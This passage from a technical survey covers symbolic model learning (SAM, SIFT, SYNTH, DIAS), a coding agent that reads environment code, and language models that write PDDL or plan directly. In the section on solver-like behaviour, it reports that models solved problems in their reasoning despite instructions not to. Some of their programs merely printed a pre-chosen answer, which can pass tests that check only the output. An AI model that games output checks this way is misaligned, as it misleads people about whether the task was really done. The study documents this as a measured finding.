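Neural agents are commonly trained for ten million steps. On Crafter, this took EMERALD just over four days on one graphics card, at 27 steps per second. After the same number of steps, the largest version of DreamerV3 tested scored 39.6 percent, compared with 50.5 percent for human experts. Even EMERALD collected a diamond in only 0.5 percent of episodes, while the experts did so in 12 percent.

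Some researchers deliberately use less data. The Atari 100k benchmark, for example, allows only 100,000 steps per game, or about two hours of play. Robotics projects often train on a large amount of data that is easy to collect so that they need less of the data that is harder to collect. V-JEPA 2 does this by using internet video to reduce the number of robot recordings it needs.

The blocks world allows a rough comparison with symbolic learning. The transformers described earlier trained on 100,000 eight-block traces, whereas SAM learned the eight-block domain from 16 transitions. But SAM's transitions listed every true atom before and after each action, while the transformers learned from sequences of actions.

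### A coding agent that reads the rules

*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, November 2026) reports much larger savings for an agent that reads the source code of its environment. The agent, OpenAI's Codex with the language model GPT-6 Astra, read the code, wrote a program to serve as the policy, tested it and revised it. It could use up to 1,600 episodes per task and had to check a program over 100 episodes before submitting it. It was not allowed to train neural networks. The finished program ran without the language model and received the same observations as the reinforcement learning agents.

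The source code is a symbolic model that people wrote, but the agent did not search with it as a planner would. It used the code only while writing the policy. Zhang and colleagues tested this method on 16 tasks, including StarCraft battles, grid puzzles and simulated walking. The final programs did better than model-free learners on 15 of them. The table gives the average number of steps needed to reach a set score on six of the tasks:

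| Task | Coding agent | Learner with a world model | Model-free learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (find a key, open a door) | 1,789 | 400,000 | Not reached |
| FourRooms (find the goal) | 3,651 | 3,100,000 | Not reached |
| Memory (recall an object seen earlier) | 1,221 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Spread (three agents cover three places) | 2,500 | 166,667 | 2,900,000 |
| LunarLander without wind | 20,316 | 1,100,000 | 2,133,333 |
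| BipedalWalker | 529,773 | 2,166,667 | 633,333 |

The world-model learner is DreamerV3 in every row except Spread, where it is SeqWM. On DoorKey, the coding agent needed less than 1/200 as many steps as DreamerV3. That total includes the 100 episodes in which the agent checked its successful program, so it used even fewer steps for trial and error. In Spread, an episode lasts 25 steps, so the 2,500 steps are exactly one 100-episode check, and the first program the agent tested must have passed in all three runs. In walking, the agent had to correct repeated falls and used only about 16 percent fewer steps than the model-free learner.

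The researchers also ran offline tests, in which the agent had the source code and a fixed set of recordings but could not try anything out. These scores are averages on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level:

| Offline tasks | Coding agent | Best learned method |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D (steering a ball through a maze) | 176.9 | 62.0 |
| AntMaze (walking a four-legged robot through a maze) | 71.7 | 63.0 |
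| Kitchen (operating appliances with a robot arm) | 90.2 | 54.4 |
| MuJoCo locomotion (running and hopping) | 59.9 | 80.6 |
| Adroit (handling objects with a robot hand) | 17.4 | 34.8 |

The agent did well where the main difficulty was deciding where to go or which object to handle next. It did badly on running and dexterous handling, which depend on precise forces at every moment. One of its walking controllers imitated the best recorded actions more closely than a simpler alternative did, but when the researchers ran it, the robot ended up behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 episodes. The ban on neural networks may explain some of these results, since it limited the agent to simpler statistical methods than its competitors could use.

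The most extreme result comes from BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with written instructions. The agent had the source code but no demonstrations or trial runs, and its programs succeeded in every test episode of all six tasks. The best learned method averaged 65.3 percent after training on 2,000 expert demonstrations per task.

### How much did the source code help?

These savings may have come partly or wholly from the language model's own knowledge, which it used in every task, rather than from the source code. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues repeated the 16 online tasks with an agent that had only a task description, documentation of the inputs and outputs, and feedback from its own trials. Access to the code gave a higher average score on eight tasks, a lower one on three and the same one on five. Three of the eight improvements were in simple coordination games, where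 the differences were less than 0.5 points. The largest improvement was on BipedalWalker, where the average score rose from 236 to 296 and scores varied much less between runs.

The agent reached 100 percent on all four grid puzzles, including DoorKey, with or without the code. The ablation compares final scores and does not report how many steps the agent needed without the code, but the limits of the experiment give an upper bound for some tasks. An episode of FourRooms lasts at most 100 steps, so 1,600 episodes can use no more than 160,000, less than a nineteenth of the 3.1 million steps that DreamerV3 needed to reach a lower standard. Much of the saving on that task must therefore have come from the agent's prior knowledge and its ability to program. The code did make the FourRooms policies more efficient, reducing the average episode from 34.4 actions to 28.4. The agent could see from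 the code that each inner wall has exactly one opening, so a program that had found the opening could treat the rest of the wall as solid.

The code mattered much more offline. On kitchen-partial, where few recordings show the whole task, access to the code raised the score from 40.9 to 96.2. The share of episodes in which the robot finished all four jobs rose from 3 to 92 percent. Without the code, the agent did worse than simple imitation of the recordings, which scored 52.5.

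The recorded rewards show that the robot has completed some job, but not which one. The source code gives the target position of each object and how close the object has to be to it. With these definitions, the agent could work out which recorded actions had moved the kettle and which had turned on a burner, then learn each job from the right examples. Written definitions are more useful offline, where the agent can't find out such things by trying actions, as it often can online.

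### Counting pretraining and human knowledge

The step counts exclude GPT-6 Astra's training data. DreamerV3 started with random weights, while the language model had probably been trained on a great deal of text about grid puzzles, StarCraft tactics and control engineering, and possibly on the environments' public source code. Withholding the source files from the agent would not remove what the model had already learned from them. A test with newly invented rules would better measure how much an agent gains from reading.

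Whether to count pretraining depends on the question. For a company that already has access to a language model, the relevant cost is what a new task adds. In this study, that averaged $0.91 per grid puzzle with the code and $0.47 without it, and rose to about $26 for the coordination games. But if a researcher wants to know which method learns most from a given amount of experience, the comparison is meaningless without the pretraining data.

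Human knowledge also makes data requirements hard to compare. A hand-written PDDL domain requires no traces because its author already knows how blocks behave. SAM can learn from one trace because someone has chosen suitable predicates, and DOORMAX depends on a person defining what a wall is. A language model that writes a PDDL domain replaces some of the author's knowledge with pretraining data. In DoorKey, the programmer had already written down every rule that DreamerV3 had to discover. The 1,789 steps and the 400,000 steps therefore measure different tasks, and the gap between them is weak evidence about the effect of symbolic representation alone.

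Some environment steps are also harder to collect than others. Anyone who can read an environment's source code can usually run it too, and 400,000 steps of a small grid puzzle take very little computation. Data is hardest to collect on real robots, where each trial takes time and can damage equipment, but the physical world has no source code to read. Zhang and colleagues suggest that engineers could use digital twins, which are detailed simulations of real systems. Someone would first have to build the simulation, and any mistakes in it could carry over into the policy.

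## Can a symbolic model be learned from recorded behaviour?

SAM, the algorithm that learned the ten-block domain from a single trace, used an unusually complete recording, with full states as well as actions and their arguments. By contrast, a robot's command log may contain only actions, and a camera may miss facts or record them incorrectly. Several recent algorithms recover most standard test domains exactly even when information is missing, but they do much less well when the recording contains errors, and nearly all of them assume that each action has a fixed outcome.

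### When states and actions are both visible

With a complete recording, SAM's two rules are enough: intersect the states before an action to find its preconditions, and compare the states before and after to find its effects. Here are two examples of unstack(x, y), the first from the three-block problem and the second from a tower with A on B and B on C:

| | unstack(B,A) | unstack(A,B) |
|---|---|---|
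| Before | on(B,A), clear(B), handempty, ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(C) | on(A,B), clear(A), handempty, on(B,C), ontable(C) |
| After | holding(B), clear(A), ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(C) | holding(A), clear(B), on(B,C), ontable(C) |

An action schema can refer only to its own arguments, so the learner ignores atoms about other blocks and replaces the block names in the remaining atoms with variables. Before the first action, on(x,y), clear(x), handempty and ontable(y) were true. Before the second, only the first three were true, so the learner drops ontable(y) from the preconditions. Both times, holding(x) and clear(y) became true, while on(x,y), clear(x) and handempty became false. The result is the same schema an engineer would write.

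Comparing the states before and after an action can miss an effect if the atom already had the value the action sets. Pressing "on" when a lamp is already lit changes nothing, so that transition doesn't show what the button does. Many of the algorithms below therefore assume that every effect changes something, a condition called well-formedness.

### Finding predicates from actions alone

SIFT, introduced in *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024), must infer both predicates and action schemas from a list of actions with their arguments, without any state information. It treats a predicate as the set of argument positions through which actions change it. For example, the predicate clear corresponds to six positions: pickup[1], putdown[1], stack[1], stack[2], unstack[1] and unstack[2], where unstack[2] is the second argument of unstack,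 the block underneath.

Each position has a sign, plus if the action makes the atom true and minus if it makes it false. In a well-formed domain, two successive changes to the same atom must have opposite signs. SIFT can test a candidate predicate by checking whether any choice of signs fits the recording. Take this trace:

1. unstack(B,A)
2. putdown(B)
3. pickup(A)
4. stack(A,C)
5. unstack(A,C)
6. putdown(A)
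7. pickup(A)

For the six-position candidate, the trace contains these changes to each block:

- A: unstack[2], pickup[1], stack[1], unstack[1], putdown[1], pickup[1]
- B: unstack[1], putdown[1]
- C: stack[2], unstack[2]

If unstack[2] is plus, the row for A makes pickup[1] minus, stack[1] plus, unstack[1] minus, putdown[1] plus and pickup[1] minus again, matching its earlier sign. The row for B is also consistent, and the row for C makes stack[2] minus. The candidate passes, and its signs are exactly those of clear. Starting with minus would have given "not clear", which is equally useful.

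Without stack[1] in the candidate, the row for A requires pickup[1], unstack[1] and putdown[1] to have three different signs. There are only two signs, so SIFT rejects this candidate.

Every constraint links two signs, which makes the test a case of two-variable satisfiability, a problem that computers solve quickly. SIFT gives one position an arbitrary sign and follows the constraints until every position has a sign or a contradiction appears. In the blocks world there are 63 candidates with one argument, 15 with two and 15 with none, so SIFT runs 93 tests. Nine candidates survive, although the hand-written domain has only five predicates. The extra ones are redundant but correct. One, for instance, is true when either of two blocks is directly on top of the other. Once SIFT has the signs, it can work out which atoms were true at each step and find the preconditions by intersection, as before.

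LOCM, an earlier system by Cresswell and colleagues, takes the same input and also looks at successive actions that share an object. But it is heuristic and finds only predicates with at most one argument, and not always all of those. Gösgens and colleagues give an abstract example that can be pictured as a machine with two slots. Pressing its button requires a part in each slot and uses up both. LOCM finds only one of the slots, because a single empty slot is enough to explain why the button can't be pressed twice in a row. SIFT provably finds every predicate that actions change, given a rich enough set of traces.

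Gösgens and colleagues tested SIFT on 14 domains, using five random traces for each, and checked the learned models on larger problems. It passed every check in 12 of them. The table gives averages over 25 runs:

| Domain | Actions per trace | Candidates tested | Candidates kept | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 85 | 93 | 9 | 100% |
| Sliding tiles | 200 | 912 | 26 | 100% |
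| Grid (keys and locked cells) | 10,000 | 290 | 29.7 | 0% |
| Grid with relocking | 800 | 1,042 | 7 | 100% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 10,000 | 352 | 126.2 | 4% |
| Sokoban with pulling | 300 | 20,740 | 3 | 100% |

In Sokoban, a random walk soon pushes boxes into corners, where they stay. The rest of the trace then varies too little to rule out wrong candidates, so about 126 remain instead of 3. Adding an action that pulls boxes back makes the domain more complicated but much easier to learn. Grid has a further problem because an unlocked cell stays unlocked, so no single trace can show that opening it from a different side would have led to the same state. SIFT learned both domains when the input also specified which states in different traces were identical.

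The 12 successes partly reflect how the researchers set up the tests. As in the tests of SAM, they used the true model to decide how much data was enough, and they made the traces just long enough for SIFT to pass. With one trace instead of five, SIFT passed only 36 percent of the checks in a package delivery domain.

### Recovering the arguments that a recording omits

The bigger practical limitation is that SIFT needs each recorded action to list all its arguments. The action unstack(B,A) includes A only because clear(A) changes, and a command log would more naturally contain unstack(B). In the sliding-tile puzzle, a player moves "up", while the STRIPS action lists the tile, its old cell and its new one.

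SYNTH makes the opposite trade. As Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner (2025) explain in *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States*, it needs to see the states but can fill in missing arguments by finding descriptions that fit exactly one object. For unstack(x), it looks for a second object z using the atoms true at the time:

- on(z, x) fits nothing, since x is always clear, so SYNTH drops it.
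- ontable(z) sometimes fits several blocks, so it would need further conditions.
- on(x, z) fits exactly one block every time, so z becomes an argument.

It can then describe other objects in terms of those it has already found. In the tile puzzle, it first finds the blank cell, then the neighbouring cell in the relevant direction, and finally the tile in that cell. Once the arguments are restored, only the easy case remains.

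SYNTH learned correct models of all 14 test domains, each from a single trace of 100 to 10,000 steps that contained about half of the usual arguments. But it can learn an incorrect model if the training problem is too small. One version of the tile puzzle needed a five-by-five board because on smaller boards some descriptions picked out a single object only by coincidence.

SYNTH also needs suitable predicates, though it can do without some that follow from others, such as clear and ontable in the blocks world. Bonet and Geffner (2026), in *Representation learning to act and plan*, describe a simple case it cannot learn. An agent occupies two neighbouring cells of a grid, one above the other, and the only predicate for its position is true of both. SYNTH has to identify one cell before the other, but no available description singles one out. A predicate for the top cell would solve this,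 but someone would have to supply it, and it would not help with agents of other shapes.

Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, combined the two methods in SYNTH+, which alternates between inventing predicates and using them to find arguments. The version for recordings with no states at all is called SIFT+. Suppose a blocks-world log contains only unstack(x), pickup(x), stack(y) and putdown(), where y is the block underneath. SIFT+ proceeds as follows:

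1. It finds a predicate that unstack and pickup make true of x, and that stack and putdown make false of whichever block it was true of. This is holding.
2. At most one block is held at a time, so SIFT+ can now fill in the missing block in stack and putdown.
3. It finds a second predicate that links the held block to y after a stack. This is on, and it reveals which block was under x before each unstack.

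SIFT+ learned correct models of all 14 domains in its test from traces that included, on average, 55 percent of the arguments. This result is stronger than SIFT's, but the conditions were favourable. The traces specified which states were identical, and the researchers removed only arguments that the algorithm could in principle recover. The search can also be slow. SIFT+ took about 31 hours to learn a domain with drivers, trucks and packages, and tested 1.5 million candidates of the new kind in that time.

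When a few predicates are visible, SYNTH+ needs even less information about the actions. Given only the map, the agent's position and bare commands such as "up" and "drop", it learned a delivery domain and inferred where the packages were.

### Learning schemas with a neural network

DIAS (Differentiable Induction of Action Schemas) uses a neural network to learn a symbolic model. Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026), in *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, trained it on the states before and after each action plus the action's name, without any arguments. For each transition, it does the following:

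1. It builds a graph with a node for each object and labelled edges for the atoms that are true and those that change.
2. A graph neural network converts each object into a vector, and an attention mechanism assigns objects to up to five slots, which serve as the action's arguments.
3. For every atom that could link those slots, DIAS holds adjustable probabilities that it is a precondition, that the action makes it true, and that the action makes it false.
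4. It uses these probabilities to predict the next state and adjusts everything to reduce the error.

If v is an atom's current value, 0 or 1, the predicted next value is

v′ = v + p · [(1 − v) · add − v · del].

Here p is the probability that the preconditions hold, and add and del are the probabilities that the action makes the atom true or false. Suppose on(A,C) is false, p is 1 and add is 0.9. The predicted probability that on(A,C) becomes true is then 0.9, and if it becomes true, training pushes add towards 1. After training, DIAS keeps every precondition and effect with a probability above one half, which gives an ordinary action schema.

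Training a model to predict the next state does little to teach it preconditions, because the recordings contain only actions that were possible. DIAS therefore adds a training term that favours as many preconditions as the data allow. Without this term, 12 of 70 runs recovered the domain exactly, compared with 56 for the full method.

DIAS used only action names and learned 9 of 14 domains exactly in all ten runs, Hanoi and Logistics in nine runs each, Sokoban in two, and two versions of a satellite domain in none. Dead ends caused the Sokoban failures, as they did with SIFT, and adding a pull action again fixed the problem. In the original satellite domain, 78 percent of the recorded picture-taking actions changed nothing, which violates well-formedness. Reiter and colleagues tuned one training setting separately for each domain. Using the same setting for every domain would have reduced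 the number of exact runs from 56 to at most 49.

One experiment tests whether symbols help by replacing the STRIPS effects in DIAS with a small neural network and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The neural version learned the domain exactly in 82 of 140 runs, compared with 110 for DIAS. It did better only in Sokoban, and it failed completely on three domains that DIAS usually or always learned. Both versions had the same data and the same way of choosing objects, so this is a much cleaner comparison than most. But the test domains follow STRIPS rules, which favours a learner that assumes them, and the training settings had been chosen for DIAS.

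### Extracting rules from a transformer

The transformers described earlier learned to predict whether each action in a trace was possible. To turn these predictions into rules, Núñez-Molina and colleagues used special test actions, each possible only when a particular atom is true. The network's predictions for these test actions after every step gave a list of true atoms, which reduced the problem to the easy case. They counted an atom as a precondition of an action if it was true before at least 95 percent of the action's occurrences, and took the most frequent change as the action's effect.

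The comparison covers three networks. The original transformer design and a variant with rotary position codes both encode each action's position in the trace. The third uses stick-breaking attention, which works backwards from the present and gives each relevant action a share of the remaining weight. If the two latest relevant actions both score 0.9, the most recent gets a weight of 0.9 and the one before it gets 0.09. This suits STRIPS, where the truth of an atom depends only on the last action that changed it.

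| Domain | Network | Long traces judged correctly | Problems solved, rules from short traces | Problems solved, rules from long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | Original | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| Blocks world | Rotary | 36% | 100% | 0% |
| Blocks world | Stick-breaking | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics | Original | 28% | 100% | 0% |
| Logistics | Rotary | 41% | 100% | 32% |
| Logistics | Stick-breaking | 99% | 100% | 100% |

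A network's accuracy on long traces was therefore a poor guide to the quality of the rules extracted from short ones. All three networks were at least 99 percent accurate on the short training traces, and taking the most common answer over many transitions probably removed most of the remaining errors. On long traces, the two weaker networks evidently made too many errors for this to help. The rules contain no positions, so they work equally well at step 10 and step 200.

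The method needs 100,000 traces, compared with five for SIFT. This may be partly because the transformer, unlike SIFT, treats stack(A,B) and stack(A,C) as unrelated symbols.

### What each method must be told

| Method | Information about actions | Information about states |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | Name and all arguments | All atoms |
| LOCM, SIFT | Name and all arguments | None |
| SYNTH | Name and the arguments needed to choose the action | All atoms of suitable predicates |
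| SIFT+ | As for SYNTH | None, though in tests it knew which states were identical |
| SYNTH+ | As for SYNTH | All atoms of some predicates |
| DIAS | Name only | All atoms, for predicates with one or two arguments |
| Transformer with stick-breaking attention | A separate symbol for each instantiated action, including impossible attempts labelled as such | All atoms at the start and end of each trace |

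Learning without states has a drawback that appears only when someone tries to use the model. SIFT's predicates have no names, so a user who wants A on C must first work out which learned predicate means "on". Bonet and Geffner point out that SIFT would need the original atoms for this, as the transformer does. SIFT also doesn't learn compact descriptions of facts that never change, such as which cells of a grid are neighbours, and the user has to supply these for each new problem.

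### Noise, hidden facts and chance

When preconditions are learned by intersecting recorded states, a single sensor error can remove a genuine one. Suppose a sensor misses a true atom 1 percent of the time. With perfect sensors, 213 examples were enough to learn the preconditions of stack to the standard set earlier. With this sensor, a genuine precondition would survive all 213 intersections with a probability of only 0.99²¹³, or about 12 percent, and more data would lower that probability. The transformer's 95 percent rule would tolerate such errors, but it could also accept a false precondition, such as the lower block being on the table, if that happened to be true in nearly all the recorded cases.

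SIFT is similarly brittle because it rejects a candidate after one contradiction. Gösgens and colleagues suggest requiring several contradictions instead, but do not test this.

Gradient-based learning should cope better with noise because each example moves the probabilities only slightly. DIAS does tolerate a little noise. Reiter and colleagues flipped randomly chosen atoms in the training states and ran each of the 14 domains five times. With an average of one wrong atom per transition, DIAS still recovered the domain exactly in 27 of the 70 runs. This fell to 19 runs with two wrong atoms, 7 with four and 1 with eight. DIAS learned their blocks world every time from clean data, but failed in all five runs with an average of one wrong atom per transition. More training data helped in only one of the five domains where they tried it.

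A learner can handle missing facts more easily than wrong ones if it knows which facts are missing. According to *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains* (2021), much of the research hides a random selection of atoms in each state, so every atom eventually becomes visible. This is a generous assumption, since a robot that cannot see inside boxes will never record their contents. SYNTH+ is designed for cases like the robot's, in which some predicates are always hidden. It can also use a predicate that is visible only locally, as when an agent sees only the packages in its own cell.

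*Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (2014) describes SLAF (Simultaneous Learning and Filtering), which tracks every combination of model and state that fits the observations. If a robot presses a button and later finds a lamp lit in the next room, SLAF keeps both the possibility that the button lit the lamp and the possibility that the lamp was already on. Later observations can rule one out. Tracking all the combinations is manageable for some classes of problem, for instance when actions have no conditional effects and always succeed. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) addresses the harder case in which the recordings are images.

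Random effects are a bigger obstacle, because SIFT, SYNTH, DIAS and the transformers all learn models in which each action has a fixed outcome. If the gripper tries to stack A on C but A slips onto the table, and the gripper then stacks B on C, the trace contains stack[2] twice in a row for block C, with no action in between that uncovers it. SIFT would treat this as a contradiction in the candidate for clear and reject a correct predicate. Requiring several contradictions before rejecting a predicate would not help much, because at a slip rate of 25 percent they accumulate as the recording gets longer.

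If the states are visible and the predicates are known, a learner can instead count how often each outcome occurs. If 75 of 100 attempts to stack a block succeed, the estimated probability of success is 0.75, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or about 0.04. The attempts can involve any blocks. Jansen and colleagues cite 2005 work by Zettlemoyer, Pasula and Kaelbling on learning in random worlds, which also started from known predicates.

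Counting becomes unreliable when the sensors are noisy too. If A appears to be on the table after one stack in a hundred, either the gripper slipped or the camera reading was wrong. The next action can sometimes show which happened. If the gripper then performs pickup(A) successfully, A must have been on the table, because taking it off C would have required unstack.

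## Can a language model write the symbolic model?

When a new machine or warehouse has no recordings to learn a domain from, someone has to write the domain. Until recently, that took a planning specialist. Language models can now do much of this work from a description in plain English. Parsers and planners usually accept what the models write, but a fair number of these files model a slightly different world from the one described.

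### What writing a domain by hand costs

*Knowledge Engineering Tools in Planning* (Shah, Chrpa and colleagues) compares ways of writing domains for three real applications: calibrating machine tools, managing road accidents and controlling city traffic. A PDDL expert writing the file by hand produced a first version quickly, but then had to run planners on toy problems, look for oddities in the plans and correct the file, repeating this many times until no more bugs turned up. Missing constraints were a frequent cause of bugs. Usually one person did all this and left no documentation. Drawing the domain as diagrams in a tool called itSIMPLE took longer at first, but required only a short period of debugging and no PDDL expertise.

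Few studies have timed this work, and those cover only small parts of it. In *MyPDDL*, Strobel and Kirsch (2020) found that people using syntax highlighting spotted 36 percent more errors in a faulty domain, and that a diagram of the object types cut the time people took to answer questions about them by 48 percent. *Planning in the Wild* (2015) describes a test of these features with eight people who knew the programming language Lisp but not PDDL, using faulty domains with 54 lines and 17 errors each. The percentages are rough because there were so few participants.

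Automatic checks catch only some mistakes. Sleath and Bercher (2023), in *Detecting AI Planning Modelling Mistakes*, call domain modelling tedious and error-prone, and list errors that tools could in principle detect. They tried well-known planning tools on 56 flawed domains, and no tool found every error. Later changes to a domain take further work. Fürschuß and co-authors studied planning-based control of a robot and an injection moulding machine, and found too little support for testing a domain or judging what a change would affect.

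### Sutton's argument and a reply

This effort may not be worthwhile in the long run. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that researchers who build their own knowledge into a system gain at first, then reach a plateau, and finally lose to general methods that use more computation. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game.

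In *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan* (2021), Hector Geffner proposes that researchers fix a language with a known meaning and have algorithms learn descriptions in that language from data. SIFT, SYNTH and DIAS all work this way.

Sutton's argument is strongest against hand-written domains. It is weaker against planners, because he names search and learning as the two methods that scale, and a planner such as LAMA contains no knowledge about blocks or trucks. But it applies to PDDL, which describes the world as objects and facts about them, because Sutton lists simple ideas about objects among the things researchers should not build in. Language models complicate the argument, since a domain written by one is a product of very large-scale learning.

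### From a text to a plan

Most systems that turn text into PDDL run some version of this loop:

1. A language model reads the description and writes a domain and an instance.
2. A parser checks the syntax and reports any errors.
3. A planner looks for a plan and reports if it finds none.
4. The language model reads these messages, edits the files and tries again.

The loop catches some mistakes and misses others. Suppose a language model describes the three-block problem, in which B stands on A and the goal is to have A on C. It might make any of these slips:

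| Slip | What happens |
|---|---|
| It misspells a predicate in one action | The parser rejects the file |
| It forgets that putting a block down empties the gripper | The file parses, but the planner finds that no plan exists |
| It forgets that a block must be clear before the gripper picks it up | The file parses, and the planner returns a plan |

After the last slip, the planner returns a plan to pick up A and then stack it on C. The plan is correct according to the file, but it won't work on the table because B is still on A. The planner reports no error, so the loop stops there. Forgotten preconditions are hard to catch through error messages because leaving them out makes more plans possible. The instance can also be wrong. If the model writes the goal as on(C,A) instead of on(A,C), the planner will solve that problem without reporting an error.

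Forgotten preconditions are also common. *ALPSBench* (Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues) tested nine language models on 24 new domains, written by hand so that the models could not have memorised them. Each model had to write the action schemas from short descriptions. On the 16 easier domains, the better models' files nearly always parsed, but the best result was only 5 domains that matched the original in behaviour, meaning that plans from each version also worked in the other. On the eight hardest domains, the most common fault was a symbolic model that allowed too much.

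The same study tested whether the models could find faults that people had planted in action schemas. The models were worst at noticing missing atoms. On yes-or-no questions without worked examples, they averaged 70.5 percent for missing atoms and 83 percent for added ones. These scores are probably out of date, because the models tested, such as GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, are now well behind the best.

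### Checking the plan against the text

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) adds a check meant to catch PDDL files that are solvable but wrong. A language model chooses freely among tools for editing, parsing and planning, for up to 50 rounds. One tool sends the finished plan to a second language model call, which compares it with the original description. The second call is not given the PDDL, so it has to judge whether the actions make sense in the situation described.

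The test covered 106 problems in four domains. The input named the actions and objects but not the predicates, preconditions or effects. A problem counted as solved only if the plan worked in a separate simulator. All the results below use the same language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Method | Elevator | Hanoi | Ring and Peg | Satellite | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 90% | 75% | 93% | 94% | 89.6% |
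| NL2Plan, an earlier text-to-PDDL system | 70% | 40% | 33% | 44% | 45.3% |
| Plan written directly, with step-by-step reasoning | 90% | 60% | 97% | 56% | 74.5% |

In Ring and Peg, a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs, but the description omits the rule that a ring cannot be moved while another lies on top of it. Without the reviewer, PDDLCoder solved only 40 percent of these problems, because many of its files let the arm pull out the bottom ring.

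The totals alone make PDDLCoder's advantage over direct planning look clearer than it is. PDDLCoder solved 16 more problems, but 14 of those came from Satellite. Satellite, Hanoi and Elevator are established planning domains, so the language model may have seen PDDL for them in training. In Ring and Peg, the only new domain, direct planning solved one more problem than PDDLCoder. Laule and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. PDDLCoder had a clearer advantage on large problems, since direct planning solved none with more than 100 objects.

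The language model matters as much as the method. PDDLCoder solved 61 percent of the problems with Gemma 4 31B but none with Llama 4 Scout, because 99 of the 106 attempts with Llama never produced valid syntax.

However, a language model can misjudge whether a file matches its description. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini both to write instances for an existing domain and to review them. People checked 24 of the model's verdicts against the descriptions and agreed with 13. The model had approved 3 unfaithful files and rejected 8 faithful ones.

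Rosa and colleagues also compared how often the whole loop accepted a file with how often the file matched a reference. On problems with numbers and durations, the loop accepted 73 percent of the files when the prompt included a worked example, but only 7 percent matched the reference. The share of correct files probably lies between these figures, because a file can differ from the reference and still be right. Repair sometimes made the results worse, and on one set of simpler problems it reduced the share of files that matched the reference from 67 to 57 percent. Extra runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar gap between acceptance and matching.

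### Short descriptions of large problems

A description can be much shorter than the PDDL that encodes it. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 10,000 blocks with all the even-numbered ones in one stack. The stack alone needs 4,999 "on" atoms, and a language model that writes them out one by one could make a mistake in any of them.

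To solve this, they have the language model write a short Python program that prints the PDDL. A loop over the even numbers takes a few lines, however tall the stack is. They tested this in four domains, with up to 100 blocks, floors, locations or children. The best models scaled perfectly when they wrote programs, but even strong models often did much worse on large problems when they wrote the PDDL directly. DeepSeek V4 Flash also used up to nearly four times as many reasoning tokens (the units of text it generates while working through a problem) when it wrote the PDDL directly.

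In a separate test with ordinary, line-by-line descriptions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote correct PDDL for problems with up to 100 blocks. When it had to plan by itself, it solved 20 percent or fewer of the problems with 30 blocks. This comparison somewhat favours PDDL. The planner ran out of time on large problems, so Jiang and colleagues counted a PDDL file as correct if it matched the reference, even when no planner had solved it. They also supplied the domain, so the language model wrote only the instance.

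### Solving the problem while describing it

The point of writing a formal description is to leave the search to a solver, but language models often do part of the search anyway. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three models to formalise scheduling problems, logic puzzles and blocks-world problems. In 85 percent of them, the model tried out or ruled out possible answers in its reasoning before writing the program, although the prompt had told it not to solve the problem. This took up 24 percent of all reasoning tokens.

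Most of this effort was wasted, because the finished program worked out the answer again. The 9 percent of programs that took part or all of the answer from the reasoning are a more serious problem. In the extreme case, the program only prints a schedule the language model has already chosen. Such a program can pass a test that checks only its output, but it is no more reliable than the reasoning behind it. When the reasoning had reached a wrong answer, all 19 programs that just printed the answer were wrong, while programs that did their own search were right 32 percent of the time.

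The problem was much smaller for PDDL. About half of the attempts at blocks-world problems in PDDL contained some solving, but it made up only 4 percent of the reasoning on average. A PDDL file has no natural place for a finished plan, whereas a Python program can print one. For the other problems, replacing the values with placeholders until the program ran removed 97 percent of the solving without reducing accuracy.

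### Asking for the plan directly

Language models were poor planners until recently, but the best ones now compete with dedicated planning programs. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave both kinds of solver the same 360 new problems from eight competition domains. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem, and the language models could not use any tools. A separate program checked every plan. The table sets the GPT-5 and LAMA scores given earlier beside those of newer models and two other planners, first with the original names and then with random strings in their place:

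| Solver | Solved with normal names | Solved with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of these problems. Newer models than Gemini 3.1 Pro have since appeared, so the best current score is probably higher.

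Which kind of solver does better depends on the domain. In Spanner, where an agent collects single-use spanners on a one-way path, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems and LAMA solved only 15. The delete relaxation is misleading here because it treats a used spanner as still usable. In Rovers, LAMA solved 34 problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16.

The test with meaningless names does not fully rule out recall. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a familiar domain behind the random strings, for example Sokoban from its grid and pushing moves. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than with the original names, so recall does not explain most of its success. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) found a larger effect when they renamed every predicate in a set of blocks-world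 problems, which cut the share of valid plans from 67.5 to 40 percent. The results for Gemini are better evidence of what strong models can do, and GPT-5's larger drop suggests that the effect of names depends heavily on the model.

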